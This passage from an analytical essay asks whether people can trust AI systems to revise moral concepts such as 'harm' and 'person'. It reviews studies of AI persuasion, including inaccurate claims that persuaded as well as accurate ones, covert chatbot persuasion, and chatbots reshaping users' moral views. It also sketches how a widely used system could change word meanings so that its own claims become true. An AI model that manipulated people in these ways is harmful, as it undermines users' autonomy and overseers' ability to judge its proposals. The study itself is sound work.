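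They suggest letting a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks make decisions, and allowing it to act only when most or all of its members agree. As a toy test, they propose showing three copies of GPT-4, set up to hold different views, invented evidence that humans believe early death is bad because of an evolutionary accident. The members would then vote on killing a human in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no. Such a parliament would probably keep protecting newborns, but it might also be slow to accept a good revision of "harm". Copies of one model may also share a blind spot, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that a decision is right.

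### Whether AI can do philosophy

A system would deserve more deference if it were good at moral philosophy, and in 2026 writers on AI were debating whether that is possible. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One argument is that evolution never selected people for philosophical ability, yet they seem to know some things that no experiment can verify, such as that the external world is real. A system designed to reason well might know more.

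Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan in which philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on graders recognising better philosophy than they can produce. One reader saw no reason to believe they can, in comments on the post published by Forethought. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as human judges did, and a lenient grader could pass its leniency on to the systems it grades. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

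Bentham's Bulldog considers another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, some giving more weight to intuitions about cases and others to simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and trust the best performers' answers in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about ethics. For example, a preference for simple theories serves physicists well, but it could lead a system to define a person as a self-aware planner and dismiss the intuition that newborns are persons. A reader suggested also asking whether the systems' rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, which is sensible but brings human judgment back in.

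*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that there may be no single correct way to extend a moral concept to a new case. People might still care that an AI extends it in the way they would endorse on reflection, because that way is theirs. The essay predicts that advanced systems will become capable of this kind of philosophy, but that getting them to practise it instead of some other kind will be harder. It also notes that ethics has no experimental results to train on. Researchers can record how moral opinion changes, but those records don't show whether the new opinion is right.

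Deferring to an AI is easier in mathematics because people don't have to trust whoever found a proof. An AI system can write the proof in a formal language, and a separate program can then check every step. People still need to make sure that the theorem means what they intended, because a valid proof can use the wrong definition. In the dispute about persons, people disagree about the definition itself. A program could confirm that newborns are not persons if a person is defined as a self-aware planner, but no one disputes that inference.

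### Why people's agreement is weak evidence

Without a proof checker, people might judge the system's revision by whether they find its case convincing. Several of the theories treat agreement as important. On Väyrynen's reading of Boyd, agreement would help to show that the system and people are talking about the same thing, and for conceptual engineers, a proposal needs acceptance. But AI systems are now very good at getting people to agree.

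In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

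The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited one to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

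These conversations were about policies rather than the boundaries of concepts, but a manager who hears the system's case for the harm revision is in a similar position. Suppose the manager has an 80% chance of coming to agree if the revision is a correction, and a 70% chance if it isn't. The manager's agreement should then raise *p* only from 0.72 to about 0.75.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, come closer to the moral case. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas, then discussed them a week later with one of the two versions. Each group moved towards the principles of its chatbot. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how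 strongly they favoured good consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

The researchers had assigned people to the chatbots at random. Participants presumably thought they had heard good arguments, but which arguments they heard was a matter of chance, so their new views are not evidence for either set of principles. In a second experiment, with 274 people, the effects extended to topics that the chatbots had not been told to discuss. Talking to the rule-based chatbot made participants more attached to rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 new policies in the study, including mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership.

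Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared an AI's influence with group pressure. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. Some participants answered alone. Others heard six actors give the same scripted answer, or heard a recorded voice they believed was an AI system, with or without a sentence or two of reasons. On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The difference between the group and the AI that gave reasons was not statistically significant.

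Participants also wrote each answer privately. With the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people pretended to agree with the group but changed their minds for the AI. That may be right, although the AI that gave no reasons produced an even smaller difference, 0.8%, while persuading people less. Venerina and colleagues also don't explain clearly how the index measures conformity, so its scores deserve less weight than Lyu and colleagues' results.

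*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it about ten times as much. This is reassuring about slow, hidden influence, but less so about a system that openly argues for a new concept, as a conceptual engineer would want it to.

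People can make their agreement better evidence by first waiting a few months, hearing an equally skilled case for the other side, and checking the factual claims. They could also have the system argue for the opposite conclusion with a separate group. If it persuaded both groups, neither group's agreement would be strong evidence. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes an even harder case, in which a system can predict that people will give one answer if it presents a question one way and a different answer if it presents it another way. The system can't then find out what people think just by asking, because its choice of how to ask determines the answer.

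### When a system changes what the words mean

None of these experiments measured whether people began to use a moral word for different things. A widely used system could bring that about, and on a causal theory of reference its revision could then come true. For "harm", it might happen like this:

1. The system uses "harm" for any loss of independence, in its warnings, in the reports it writes and in its answers to schoolchildren.
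2. People get used to relying on it to tell them what is harmful, and they correct one another to match.
3. After some years, loss of independence is what mainly regulates how people use the word.
4. On Boyd's theory, "harm" now refers to loss of independence, so anyone who says that a phone buyer who has lost some independence has been harmed is speaking truly.

The phone buyer is no better or worse off than at the start. The system has made its sentence true by changing the language. The word "girl" changed in a similar way when it came to apply only to female children, though nobody had discovered a mistake. If the same thing happened to "person", it could one day be true to say that newborns are not persons. Newborns would still feel as much pain as before, but a hospital that read its old rule in the new sense would stop protecting them.

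Temporal externalism, which lets later use settle what people meant all along, may add less support for the system than it seems to. Jackman's version excludes changes that spread for reasons unrelated to the subject, as the use of "zipper" did. On Wedgwood's theory, a word's role in guiding action fixes its reference, so the new usage could still be a mistake that everybody makes. The problem is therefore most serious for theories that tie reference closely to whatever regulates a word's use.

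It also affects the threshold. If *p* is the chance that the revision is true of the word as people use it today, a system can raise *p* by getting people to copy it. So *p* has to be based on how people used the word before the system began to influence them. To estimate it, people would need dated records, from before the system was in wide use, of how they judged disputed cases and why. They could also compare communities that use the system heavily with communities that have studied the same evidence about the app without using the system. If only the heavy users came to call the phone buyer harmed, the system's influence would be the most likely explanation.
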